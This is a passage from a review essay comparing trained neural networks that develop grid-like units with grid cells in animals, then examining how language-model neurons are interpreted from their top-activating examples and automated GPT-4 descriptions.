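
The result also depends on what the researcher measures. In Hawes and Nolan's agents, the third component seemed unnecessary at the speeds used in training and became important only at other speeds. In *Navigation task and action space*, the effect of adding noise to units also depended on the task. When agents had to localise themselves relative to their surroundings, noise in the place-like units did the most harm, but in another task, noise in any single unit was catastrophic. Schøyen and colleagues measured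 accuracy over 20 steps in familiar environments, so their grid-like units might still be useful on longer paths or at unusual speeds. Researchers who run ablation studies on language models also have to choose what to measure.

### What grid cells do in animals

The best evidence that real grid cells contribute to path integration comes from an experiment that disrupted them selectively. Gil, Ancau and colleagues (2018), in *Impaired path integration in mice with disrupted grid cell firing*, removed NMDA receptors from a region next to the hippocampus. This disrupted the grid cells without affecting the activity of other spatially selective cells in the entorhinal cortex or the hippocampus, and the mice became worse at path integration. In contrast, Schøyen's removal of grid-like units from a trained network did not impair it. The two experiments are not fully comparable, because deleting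 a receptor throughout a region can also change cells in ways that recordings of their spatial firing don't reveal.

Other experiments provide similar but less specific evidence. In *Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model*, adult mice from a genetic model of Alzheimer's disease searched for food in complete darkness and then returned to a refuge. They reached it on their first contact with the wall 29% of the time, compared with 57% for healthy mice of the same age. Mice of this type have impaired grid cells, but the researchers tested path integration in a separate group without implanted electrodes, so the study links the two impairments only at the group level. *Path integration deficits are associated with phosphorylated tau accumulation* reports that suppressing the entorhinal cortex also impairs path integration, which shows that the region matters but doesn't isolate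 the role of its grid cells.

If grid cells integrate movement, their pattern should be most useful when the animal cannot see. Hafting and colleagues found that the pattern persisted in rats in the dark. But Chen, Manson and colleagues (2016), in *Absence of Visual Input Results in the Disruption of Grid Cell Firing*, found that darkness significantly disrupted it in mice, even when their head-direction cells still gave largely accurate information.

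More recent recordings suggest that grid cells' code can still work when their maps look disrupted. Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025), in *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, recorded 931 grid cells in 17 mice. Each mouse left a home base, searched for a lever whose location kept changing, pressed it and returned home for food. Many trials took place in the dark. The cells had clear grids when the mice foraged freely, but not during this task. Two maps of the same cell from free foraging had a median correlation of 0.813, while a foraging map and one from the homing task in the dark had a correlation of 0.014.

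Yet pairs of cells that fired together during foraging still fired together during the task. Across 1,863 pairs, the strength of this relationship in the two conditions correlated at 0.89. Peng and colleagues found that the grid pattern shifted to anchor itself to the lever, and that the direction the cells encoded drifted during a trial. This drift predicted the direction in which the mouse headed home. A rate map drawn in room coordinates blurs because it averages over these shifted and rotated patterns, so grid scores from the task would not show that the cells were still tracking movement.

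Grid cells may also represent places other than the animal's current position. *Brain “GPS” cells determine where to go in rats*, a 2026 news report from the European Animal Research Association, describes an experiment in which rats chased a fast-moving piece of food. When the food swung behind a rat, the grid cells' activity followed the food instead of the rat's movement. The network in Schøyen's experiment had to output only its current position, so its training did not reward this ability.

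The brain and these networks also seem to update position differently. Dorrell and Whittington cite measurements of connections between entorhinal neurons that match the shifted wiring of hand-built attractor models, in which conjunctive cells move the grid pattern. They know of no trained network that uses this mechanism, and consider the discrepancy unresolved. Cueva and Wei point to a 2012 report of band-like cells in the entorhinal cortex, so band cells may still have a role in animals. Schøyen and colleagues propose silencing specific cell types in animals and following the path-integration error over time. If other cells gradually compensated, the error would rise and then fall, and a single late measurement would miss the effect.

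## Objectives and constraints that produce grid units in later models

Since nobody has observed place cells with a suppressed ring, a model that needs them is a weak explanation of grid cells. Several groups have obtained hexagonal units from other objectives, and one group has trained a path integrator that has no such units. Comparing these models helps separate the causes of the four grid properties: hexagonal firing, shifted copies within a module, several modules, and conjunctive cells.

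### Codes that preserve distance

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, kept plain Gaussian place cells as the readout target and added a rule about distance. If v(x) lists the units' activations at position x, then for every small step Δx the rule requires

‖v(x + Δx) − v(x)‖ ≈ s‖Δx‖,

with the same scale s in every direction. The network enforces this by rescaling its velocity input. Suppose that a 1 cm step east would otherwise change the activity by 2 and a 1 cm step north by 0.5. With s = 1, the network processes the first as a step of 0.5 cm and the second as a step of 2 cm, so that both change the activity by about 1.

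Training reduces the error in reconstructing place-cell activity from a weighted sum of the units' activations, and the error in predicting the code at the next position. Hexagonal patterns appeared in linear networks and in nonlinear ones, including those with tanh activations.

The tanh result is unexpected because tanh treats positive and negative values alike, and hexagons in earlier networks had depended on treating them differently. But Xu and colleagues also ruled out negative readout weights, reasoning that grid cells excite place cells. This means a map and its negative are no longer interchangeable, since no negative weight can turn one back into the other. The restriction may therefore have the same effect as non-negative activations.

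Preserving distances can produce hexagons even without path integration. Dorrell and Whittington describe a 2024 model by Pettersen and others, *Self-supervised grid cells without path integration*, in which nearby positions must be as far apart in the code as they are on the floor. They explain its hexagons with the same ring of waves as for centre-surround targets. A wave much longer than the neighbourhood changes too little within it to represent distances, and a very short wave makes the codes for close neighbours too different. Waves of intermediate length preserve distances best, whatever their direction.

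This removes the need for implausible place cells, but the resulting lattices fall into two groups rotated by about 30 degrees relative to each other, unlike those in a real module.

### Codes that a matrix can update

Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, began with movement. They required that every step Δx have its own matrix T(Δx) such that

g(x + Δx) = T(Δx) g(x)

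at every position x. The matrix for a step north has to work everywhere, so an animal could work out the result of a route it has never taken.

The effect on the code is easiest to see for an angle θ. Take two units with activities cos(nθ) and sin(nθ). After a turn of Δθ, the first becomes

cos(nΔθ) cos(nθ) − sin(nΔθ) sin(nθ),

which is a weighted sum of the two old activities, with weights that depend only on the turn. Each frequency takes up two units in this way, so a population of N units has room for fewer than N/2 frequencies. On a floor, the same argument limits the code to a constant plus a small number of waves.

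Most such codes are meaningless mixtures. To choose among them, Dorrell and colleagues ruled out negative activity, limited each unit's average squared activity, and minimised

L = ∬ exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2σ²) χ(x, x′) p(x) p(x′) dx dx′.

The exponential is large when two positions have similar codes. The factor p gives more weight to places the animal visits often, and χ gives little weight to pairs of positions closer than a length l, which the animal doesn't need to tell apart.

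The units become shifted copies of one map because few frequencies are available. As in the theory of centre-surround targets, the best maps have the smallest baseline that keeps them non-negative. Adding harmonics to a wave raises its lowest point, which reduces the baseline and turns the map into a lattice. Each lattice needs many frequencies, but the whole population has to share fewer than N/2. Shifted copies all contain the same frequencies, so every unit can have a low baseline within that limit.

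Hexagons arise because only a limited range of wavelengths is useful. Waves much longer than the area the animal visits hardly vary within it, and waves shorter than l distinguish positions close enough to share a code. The useful frequencies lie in a broad ring between these limits, and a hexagonal lattice fits the most frequencies into that ring.

Whether there are several modules depends on the exponential. Suppose one pair of positions is 0.5σ apart in the code and another is 3σ apart, and a change to the code could add 0.5σ to either distance. The exponential would fall by 0.28 for the close pair but by only 0.009 for the distant one, so training would mainly separate the pair that is easy to confuse. If the objective rewarded squared distance instead, the gains would be 0.75σ² and 3.25σ², and training would push the distant pair further apart.

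With the exponential, combining modules whose frequencies are in simple ratios is wasteful, because they fail to distinguish many of the same pairs of positions. On a straight track, modules with spacings of 40 and 60 cm return to the same joint state after 120 cm, compared with 280 cm for spacings of 40 and 56 cm. The best codes that Dorrell and colleagues found contain several modules whose frequencies avoid simple ratios.

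They optimised the waves directly, so no network learned the code from simulated paths. A separate matrix for every movement is also hard to picture as a circuit of neurons, and it gives conjunctive cells no role. Dorrell and Whittington think movement signals that gate the connections could solve both problems.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells*, trained a recurrent network with matrices that depended on movement. As Dorrell and Whittington summarise it, the network's activity was non-negative and its overall size was fixed. One training term separated the codes of different positions, using the exponential above, another preserved local distances, and a third limited the network's capacity. The network developed several modules, each with a single orientation.

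Three of these researchers had also written the 2022 critique based on the sweep of 11,000 networks, and part of that critique applies to their own model. Probably no one would have chosen this combination of terms without knowing what grid cells look like. Still, the terms are an improvement on the centre-surround target because none of them assumes a type of cell that nobody has seen.

### Path integration without grid-like units

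The recurrent network in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* (Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues, 2025) receives velocities and a constant signal that identifies one of six environments. Its recurrent units feed 100 output units, and a fixed rule turns their activity into an estimate of position. The rule assigns each output unit a centre, which is the average of all visited positions, weighted by the unit's activity at each one. The estimate is the average of these centres, weighted by the units' current activity. If only two units are active, with centres at 20 and 60 cm along a wall and activations of 3 and 1, the estimate is 30 cm.

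Training minimised the squared error of this estimate plus a penalty on the recurrent units' activity, and no unit's activity could be negative. The output units developed maps like those of place cells, the most active recurrent units resembled border cells, and none were grid-like.

Pettersen and colleagues conclude that path integration may not require grid cells, though an animal could still use them for it. This is a sensible reading, but the task is unusual in that the network is not given its starting position and has to infer it from its movements and from the fact that paths never leave the enclosure. Border-like units are well suited to this, and a network given its starting position might have relied on them less.

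A hexagonal pattern did appear elsewhere in the model. When Pettersen and colleagues plotted the centres of the output units over 100 long paths, the centres clustered near the points of a roughly hexagonal lattice, most clearly in the square enclosures. No single unit's rate map contains this lattice, so grid scores would not have revealed it. The researchers also found that the centres of place cells recorded in mice were more clustered than chance would predict, but in most animals they formed no clear lattice.

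### Predicting masked sensory input

*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (May 2026) trains a network to predict sensory readings, with no position target. The arena has 1,024 sensory channels, each with values that vary smoothly and randomly across the floor. At every step, the network receives its turn and speed, along with a randomly masked version of the readings at its current location, and has to predict the complete readings at the next location. Half of its 2,048 units receive this input, and the other half receive signals only from other units. The network also follows Dale's law, a rule based on real neurons, which makes each unit's outgoing connections either all excitatory or all inhibitory.

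Place-like units appeared in both halves of the network, while grid-like units appeared mostly in the half without direct input. Lowering the grid-score cutoff from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the number of grid-like units from 58 (about 3% of the network) to 542 (26%), including units whose triangular pattern bends near the walls. The sensory channels would be a convenient baseline for judging whether 542 is more than chance would produce, because they are smooth random maps of the same arena and could be scored the same way.

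The count also depends on the architecture. When the researchers removed Dale's law, the number of units above 0.3 fell from 58 to 3, and when they let each unit learn a constant bias, none exceeded 0.3. The sensory input was just as smooth in these versions, so smooth input alone cannot explain the 58 units.

But the fall from 58 to 3 looks less striking given the variation between seeds, since both numbers are within one and a half standard deviations of the ten-seed average of 30.0. A proper comparison would need several seeds for each version. The maps are better evidence that Dale's law matters, because without it they became irregular, with stripes or scattered peaks.

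The paper also tests 1,000 configurations, combining ten levels each of noise, masking and the rate at which activity decays. Each configuration had one seed, and the cutoff was 0.1. Place-like units appeared almost everywhere. Grid-like patterns appeared mainly at higher noise levels, and heavy masking prevented them, although the paper gives no separate count for that condition. The abstract therefore overstates the result when it says the two codes coexist across 1,000 configurations. The tested noise levels also stop at 0.45, well below the default of 0.8, so the sweep doesn't show how stable the results are around that default.

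Grid-like units still emerged when the researchers removed the motion input. The network could presumably infer movement from the change between successive observations, so it may still have performed some form of path integration. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* reports hexagonal patterns from a related objective, in which a network predicts its future sensory state and also path-integrates.

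The table compares the five main models. None of them accounts for conjunctive cells.

| Model | Objective | Main constraints | Path integration required? | Grid properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Reproduce Gaussian place cells | Equal change in all directions; non-negative readout weights | Yes | Hexagons; several modules only if built in |
| Dorrell and colleagues | Make positions distinguishable | One matrix per movement; non-negative, limited activity | Yes | Hexagons, shifted copies, several modules |
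| Schaeffer and colleagues | Separate positions and preserve local distances | Movement-dependent matrices; non-negative activity of fixed size; limited capacity | Yes | Hexagons, shifted copies, several modules |
| Pettersen and colleagues | Output a position through a fixed decoding rule | Non-negative activity; penalty on recurrent activity | Yes | None |
| *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* | Predict the next sensory observation | Dale's law; no bias; noise | Not explicitly | Hexagons in a single module |

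### How the ingredients combine

Dorrell and Whittington fit most of this literature into one account. They begin with efficient coding, representing position as accurately as possible with limited resources. In the most natural versions of this problem, the best code consists of place cells. Objectives that favour a ring of waves produce hexagons, but with the misaligned orientations described above.

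The misalignment makes sense because aligned lattices encode position poorly. In an aligned module, positions one lattice period apart produce the same activity in every cell, whereas a cell with a rotated lattice could respond differently to them. Alignment helps only when the code must also be easy to update. In the models that Dorrell and Whittington review, adding path integration aligns the grids.

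The number of modules depends on how the objective measures the quality of the code. Ten on/off units can mark ten positions if each position has its own unit, but up to 1,024 if positions can use any combination. But combinations are harder to read. Suppose units A and B are both active at one position, and each is also active at many others. Adding their activities gives 2 at the right position but still gives 1 wherever only one is active. Removing those false responses takes a nonlinear step, such as a threshold. Combinations therefore score little better under an objective that assumes a purely linear readout, so such an objective leads to at most one module.

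Dorrell and Whittington tested this by optimising a small population under each pair of conditions.

| | Linear measure of quality | Nonlinear measure of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Without path integration | Place cells | Cells with several irregularly placed fields |
| With path integration | One grid module | Several grid modules |

These results hold only when units are scarce. Place cells are best in all four cases when there are more units than positions to distinguish. A rat has tens of thousands of grid cells by their estimate, and 10,000 place cells could mark one square metre at a resolution of 1 cm. It is reasonable to assume that units are scarce for an animal that ranges over a much larger area.

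The account explains very well why so many earlier models stopped at one module. The positive evidence for the nonlinear measure is weaker, because Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several modules emerge without being built in, and both use the same exponential term. The 2025 network of Pettersen and colleagues, which they don't discuss, also counts against their claim that path integration, position coding and biological constraints robustly produce grids, since it has all three but no grid-like units. Dorrell and Whittington do say that the exact set of necessary constraints is still unclear, especially for standard recurrent networks, and this network supports that caveat.

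*A group theoretic perspective on path integration* (Kunin, Kymn and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why the target matters even when the task is the same. Kunin and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network trained to combine a sequence of movements learns one wave at a time, in order of each wave's contribution to the target. Units abruptly specialise in individual waves, and units that share a wave spread their shifts evenly. Kunin and colleagues call these groups modules. But a unit tuned to a single wave has a striped map, so the groups may resemble the band cells found in trained path integrators more than the brain's hexagonal modules.

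### The public reviews

eLife published Dorrell and Whittington's article with three public reviews and a reply. All three reviewers thought the article overstated the experimental evidence linking grid cells to path integration. One pointed out that grid cells might perform the integration or might only reflect its result, an ambiguity that also arose in the ablation studies. Another noted that even the most selective experiment in mice allows other interpretations. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to tone down these passages, though they still think the combined evidence favours path integration.

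A reviewer argued that researchers who adjust a model's parameters until grids appear cannot also use the grids as evidence for the model's function. Dorrell and Whittington disagreed, giving much the same answer as they had to the charge of fine-tuning. They said that nearly every theory has parameters, and that a theory with very specific parameter values may still be useful. They also recommended parameter sweeps to show how far a model's claims depend on those values.

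Another objection is that real modules are not perfect sets of shifted copies, the property their argument relies on most. Recordings have found small but consistent differences in orientation and spacing within a module, and a single cell's firing spots differ in strength. Dorrell and Whittington answered that Sorscher's path-integrating networks show roughly similar variation, and that even careful measurements have not found the 30-degree offsets seen in models without path integration. Their answer preserves the distinction between the two kinds of model, but a theory that requires exact copies still does not account for the variation.

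The same reviewer suggested that if accuracy and path integration already produce one module, the others might exist for a different reason. Dorrell and Whittington conceded that they could be wrong but said that no such alternative currently exists. The reviewer also worried that models fitted closely to grid cells leave out border cells and head-direction cells, which also contribute to navigation.

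### Inferring an objective from its units

One reading of these models is that it is hard to learn what a network does from the tuning of its units. Reproducing place cells, preserving distances and predicting masked sensations are quite different objectives, yet all can produce hexagonal grids. Networks trained to report coordinates have developed rectangular lattices, no lattices, or border-like units, depending on the other constraints. These results support the 2022 critique's conclusion that the relation between objectives and tuning is many-to-many.

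Dorrell and Whittington draw a more optimistic lesson under the heading "Single Neurons are Pleasingly Constraining". In their view, four facts about a fairly small population of neurons have ruled out many theories. Theories based only on efficient coding fail to align the grids. Another theory derives grid cells from the probabilities of moving between places, but its modules contain only two units each, and many of their maps are bands or blobs. An older theory, based on interference between brain rhythms, cannot explain conjunctive cells.

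The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they rely on different facts. A hexagonal firing pattern by itself rules out very little, since four of the five models in the comparison above produce it. Shared orientation and multiple modules rule out much more. Researchers discovered these properties by recording individual neurons, but they are relations between neurons. Precise measurements of single neurons can therefore be very informative about theory when compared across neurons, though the tuning of any one neuron is much less informative.

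Even a precise prediction can distinguish between theories only if they disagree about it by more than the measurement error. Several theories predict a constant ratio between the spacings of successive modules, within the range found in animals. But Dorrell and Whittington report that a theory without a constant ratio also seems to fit the measurements, and that recording several modules at once is technically difficult.

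The surviving theories all describe grid cells as an accurate, path-integrating code under biological limits, but they use different objectives. Researchers already knew the four properties when they built these theories, so predictions about other measurements are a harder test. Dorrell and colleagues, for example, derived small angles between the orientations of successive modules, and these match recordings.

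Most of the theories also predict regular lattices in three dimensions, but grid cells recorded there have irregularly scattered fields. In flying bats, researchers found that the fields had local order but no global lattice. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* reproduces this result, though the paper suggests that uneven coverage of the volume may be the cause. Dorrell and Whittington point instead to 2026 recordings by Qi and Yartsev, which suggest that the scattered fields are a sequence of two-dimensional projections. If so, the irregular maps would result from plotting the activity in the wrong coordinates, much as room coordinates hid the grid pattern in mice finding their way home in the dark.

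## Reading a language-model neuron from its strongest examples

Researchers usually judge what a language-model neuron responds to by looking at the passages that activate it most. They run the model on a large collection of texts, sort the texts by the neuron's highest activation in each, keep the top ten or twenty, and look for something these texts share, such as a topic, a word or a grammatical form. They then use what they find to describe the neuron, and often to name it.

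A neuron's 20 strongest examples from a collection of 100,000 texts are only 0.02% of the collection, and the neuron may respond to other things in the rest. Interpreting a neuron from these examples would work well if its activation measured how clearly a text shows a single property, because the strongest examples would then be the clearest ones.

### A description that fits only the top 20

Suppose a neuron activates on 1,000 of 100,000 texts. A researcher reads the 20 texts that activate it most strongly, sees that they are all about chess, and calls it a chess neuron. This table uses invented numbers to show the neuron's activation on all 100,000 texts.

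| Activation | Texts | About chess | About something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 to 9 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 to 6 | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| Above 0 but below 3 | 600 | 30 | 570 |
| 0 | 99,000 | 150 | 98,850 |

The neuron in this example responds to people resigning. Its strongest activations come from reports of chess games, which often end when a player resigns, but most of the texts that activate it are about politicians and employees leaving their jobs. Chess texts in which nobody resigns don't activate it.

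The chess description fits all of the top 20 texts, but it misses most of the texts that activate the neuron. Its precision, the share of matching texts that activate the neuron, is 50% (150 of the 300 chess texts). Its recall, the share of activating texts that match the description, is 15% (150 of 1,000). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.23.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) points out that checking a description against the strongest examples measures only recall. The check can therefore expose a description that is too narrow, but not one that is too broad. In the paper's hypothetical example, a neuron responds to pets, and the dataset has six images, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" has perfect recall, although half of the animals don't activate the neuron. "Dog" has perfect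 precision but misses the cat.

### The sentiment neuron

One of the best-known claims about a single unit in a language model came from a classifier rather than a list of the texts that activated the unit most. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network at OpenAI to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, or 38 billion bytes. The network was an LSTM variant with a single layer of 4,096 units, and one pass through the data took about a month on four graphics processors.

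Radford and his co-authors tested whether a network trained only to predict text would learn something useful for other tasks. They ran labelled reviews through it, recorded the final value of each unit, and trained a classifier to use a weighted sum of these values to predict whether a review was positive or negative. With only a few hundred labelled examples, the classifier beat all previous results on a standard set of sentences from film reviews.

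This efficiency suggested that only a few units mattered. The classifier was trained with an L1 penalty on the total size of its weights, which pushes most of them to zero and helps most when few inputs matter. When the researchers looked at how much each unit contributed, they found one that seemed to track sentiment by itself.

They then tested this unit on film reviews from IMDB. Its final activations fell into two clearly separated groups, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A single threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. A strong earlier method trained on labelled reviews had reached 91.87%, and the best method at the time reached 94.09%.

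Chance cannot explain such a result, even though the unit was picked from 4,096. On 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, a unit unrelated to sentiment would be right 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The best of 4,096 such units would reach only about 56%.

The accuracy figure is also much better evidence than a list of strong examples, because it covers every test review, including those where the unit's activation was ambiguous. The researchers printed the unit's activation character by character for six reviews, chosen at random from 100 "high contrast" ones, but the claim doesn't depend on these six.

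However, all the texts in the main test were reviews, so the result doesn't show how the unit behaves on a news report or a recipe. Even other kinds of review can cause difficulty. On Yelp reviews of businesses, the classifier that used all the units improved by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. Radford and colleagues suggest that the network had learned little about matters such as hospitality and location because it was trained on product reviews.

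They also infer from the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% that the one unit holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment. The gap does show that the other units add little to this one, but it would also be small if several of them held copies of the same information. Removing the unit would distinguish between these possibilities.

### One BERT neuron with several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested whether a neuron's apparent meaning stays the same when the dataset changes. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, reads a whole sentence at once. Its final layer produces 768 numbers for a marker at the start of the sentence. These numbers are often used to summarize the sentence, and the researchers treated each one as a neuron.

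They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model. The table shows what happened with neuron 221.

| Dataset | Sentences | What the printed top sentences share |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They report an event and begin with its date |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |
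| Random sample of Wikipedia | 203,736 | None printed |

Anyone who had used only the Quora questions would have had good reason to call this a neuron for song meanings.

To find out how common the problem is, the researchers read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction, which combines all 768 neurons with random weights, and the rest contained random sentences. Two people judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether the sentences were top examples or random ones.

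| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Patterns were much more common in the top sentences than in random sentences. They were also stronger, covering about seven of the ten sentences on average, compared with five in the random sets that had a pattern. But the random directions did just as well as the neurons, so a clear pattern in the top ten is no evidence that BERT uses that neuron to represent anything in particular. The patterns also changed with the dataset, and Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

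Their explanation begins with how BERT arranges sentences. If we treat a sentence's 768 numbers as coordinates, similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. A simple classifier could tell from the coordinates alone which dataset a sentence came from. The top sentences for any direction lie at the edge of the dataset's region on that side. If several of them are neighbours, they will share a subject, even if moving in that direction elsewhere doesn't bring more of that subject. A different dataset has a different cluster at its edge, so the same direction seems to have a different meaning.

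The researchers checked this by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions with a pattern (an average score of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for directions without one (0.010). The difference is statistically convincing, but both scores are so low that local clusters may explain only some of the patterns.

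Unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. One Quora question about the lyrics of a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places. The illusion remained after the researchers removed the most distant 10%, so these outliers are not the whole cause. Some of the patterns may also be imaginary, since the six annotators differed widely in how many they saw, from 0.56 per direction to 1.6.

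Still, some of BERT's neurons have a consistent relation to certain words. In another test, the researchers sorted sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single dataset, it did for 23–30% of the combinations of neuron and word. The frequency rose in all four datasets or fell in all four for only 1.6% of combinations, but the expected figure would be about 0.06% if the datasets were unrelated. This test can detect a relation that the top ten sentences obscure, probably because it uses every sentence.

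The random directions might do less well in other parts of a language model. BERT's final coordinates resemble Banino's linear layer, where mixing the units need not change what the network computes. In the blocks between attention layers, a fixed function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to assign a meaning to individual neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined earlier layers only informally.

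### Descriptions written by GPT-4

Reading top texts by hand is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, read the texts and describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The researchers ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, picked the five with the highest activations. GPT-4 received these excerpts with every token's activation marked and wrote a short description of the neuron. In a separate step, GPT-4 received only the description and some other excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The description's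 score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, so a perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

Most descriptions scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, gives the average score as 0.15. A correlation of 0.15 means the predictions account for only about 2% of the variation in activation. According to Atkinson and Feucht's lecture notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the model under study was larger.

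OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports more than 1,000 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. Another research group later counted about 1,700, which is still well under 1% of the total. OpenAI adds that most of the high-scoring neurons are not very interesting, and that even a high-scoring description could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text because it only describes a correlation.

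Descriptions written by people also scored poorly, so GPT-4 is not the only reason for the low scores. Many neurons may have no short description, either because they are polysemantic or because people have no word for what the neurons respond to.

Some of the better scores were probably high by chance. Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure, with GPT-4 writing the descriptions but a weaker model predicting the activations. Neurons that had originally scored above 0.35 averaged 0.23. The weaker model must account for part of the drop, but randomly chosen neurons averaged 0.12, compared with 0.15 originally. Selecting neurons for high scores favors those whose scores were too high by chance, and a second measurement corrects this.

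Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that were easier to describe than single neurons. Their program adjusted a random direction to raise its score, wrote a new description, and repeated both steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons, so the layer contains directions that suit the method. But because the program searched for high scores, the scores are not independent evidence that the model uses those directions.

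### Missed and false activations

The high scores are less reassuring than they look. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly picked 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and measured the precision and recall of the neurons' descriptions.

To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit a description and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron activated on them. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fit the description. They checked the test sentences by hand, judged more than 95% valid, and excluded the faulty or ambiguous ones.

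Even the most successful of more than 300,000 descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, an average recall of 0.50 and a mean F1 score of 0.56. About a third of the activations they predicted did not happen, and they missed half of the actual activations. The descriptions still contain information about the neurons, because the F1 score fell to 0.00 when the researchers paired neurons with descriptions at random.

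GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to days of the week, but the neuron also activated on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it tended not to activate on days without "on" before them. The neuron seems to depend partly on the word "on" followed by a certain kind of noun, and days of the week were probably the most striking examples. Another neuron's description was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but that neuron activated about as strongly on words for large changes. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 descriptions with missed activations, and at least six involved such opposites. In most cases, though, the missed texts shared a theme unrelated to the description, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron.

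The test is strict because any activation above zero counts. A neuron that activates strongly on days of the week and very weakly on a hundred other words would have low recall, even if the weak activations hardly affect the model. A description might still be useful if it explicitly covers only strong activations. But this objection applies less to precision errors, where the neuron does not activate at all on words that fit the description.

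A description with these errors can still get a high simulation score because the score depends on only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates on "2000" but not on "2001", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". If 1% of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The other 95% of the time, the description can get a perfect score, even though half of what it predicts is wrong.

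The chess neuron would pass in the same way. The description is wrong about only 1% of its texts, namely the 850 that activate the neuron but have nothing to do with chess and the 150 about chess that leave it inactive. Five random texts would therefore include none of these 95% of the time. If a tester instead drew five texts at random from the 1,000 that activate the neuron, at least one would almost certainly be unrelated to chess.

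Oikarinen and colleagues generalised this criticism in 2025 by testing 18 ways of scoring descriptions. They took a correct description and either randomly deleted half of the texts it covered or added texts it shouldn't cover, both of which should lower the score. Only five methods passed both tests, including the F1 score and ordinary correlation. Correlation failed when the sample consisted of top and random examples, as the GPT-2 XL sample did, so the problem lies in the choice of texts rather than the correlation formula.

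Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that affect the model's output. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the activations they have for 2000 should change the answer to 2001. In tasks involving numbers, verbs, places and other concepts, the researchers swapped the activations of neurons whose descriptions mentioned the relevant concept. Except for numbers, this had about as much effect as swapping randomly chosen neurons. Swapping neurons chosen by their measured activation on the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the layers contained suitable neurons that the descriptions failed to identify.

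### Automated description in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly apply automated description to the features of sparse autoencoders, which are even more numerous than neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that one public collection, covering two models in Google's Gemma 2 family, would require tens of millions of descriptions. At this scale, cost limits how thoroughly researchers can test each description.

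Many descriptions still start from a few top examples. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (August 2026), which studies models that process images and text, uses up to five top samples per feature to generate a one-sentence description. It then calculates the description's F1 score on further positive samples and random negative ones. This is better than no test, but random negatives rarely include the difficult cases. Only about one in 660 of the texts that leave the chess neuron inactive is about chess.

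A simple improvement is to take examples from further down the list. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a method that stores the 1,000 strongest activations for each feature and draws 15 of them at random. For the chess neuron, roughly 13 of the 15 examples would be about something other than chess, and the description would probably mention resigning.

The tests have also become broader. *FADE* (2025) scores a description on four measures, which *Semantic Regexes* (2025) also uses:

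| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether new texts written to fit the description activate the feature more than random texts |
| Responsiveness | Whether existing texts that fit the description activate it more than others |
| Purity | Whether its strong activations occur only on texts that fit |
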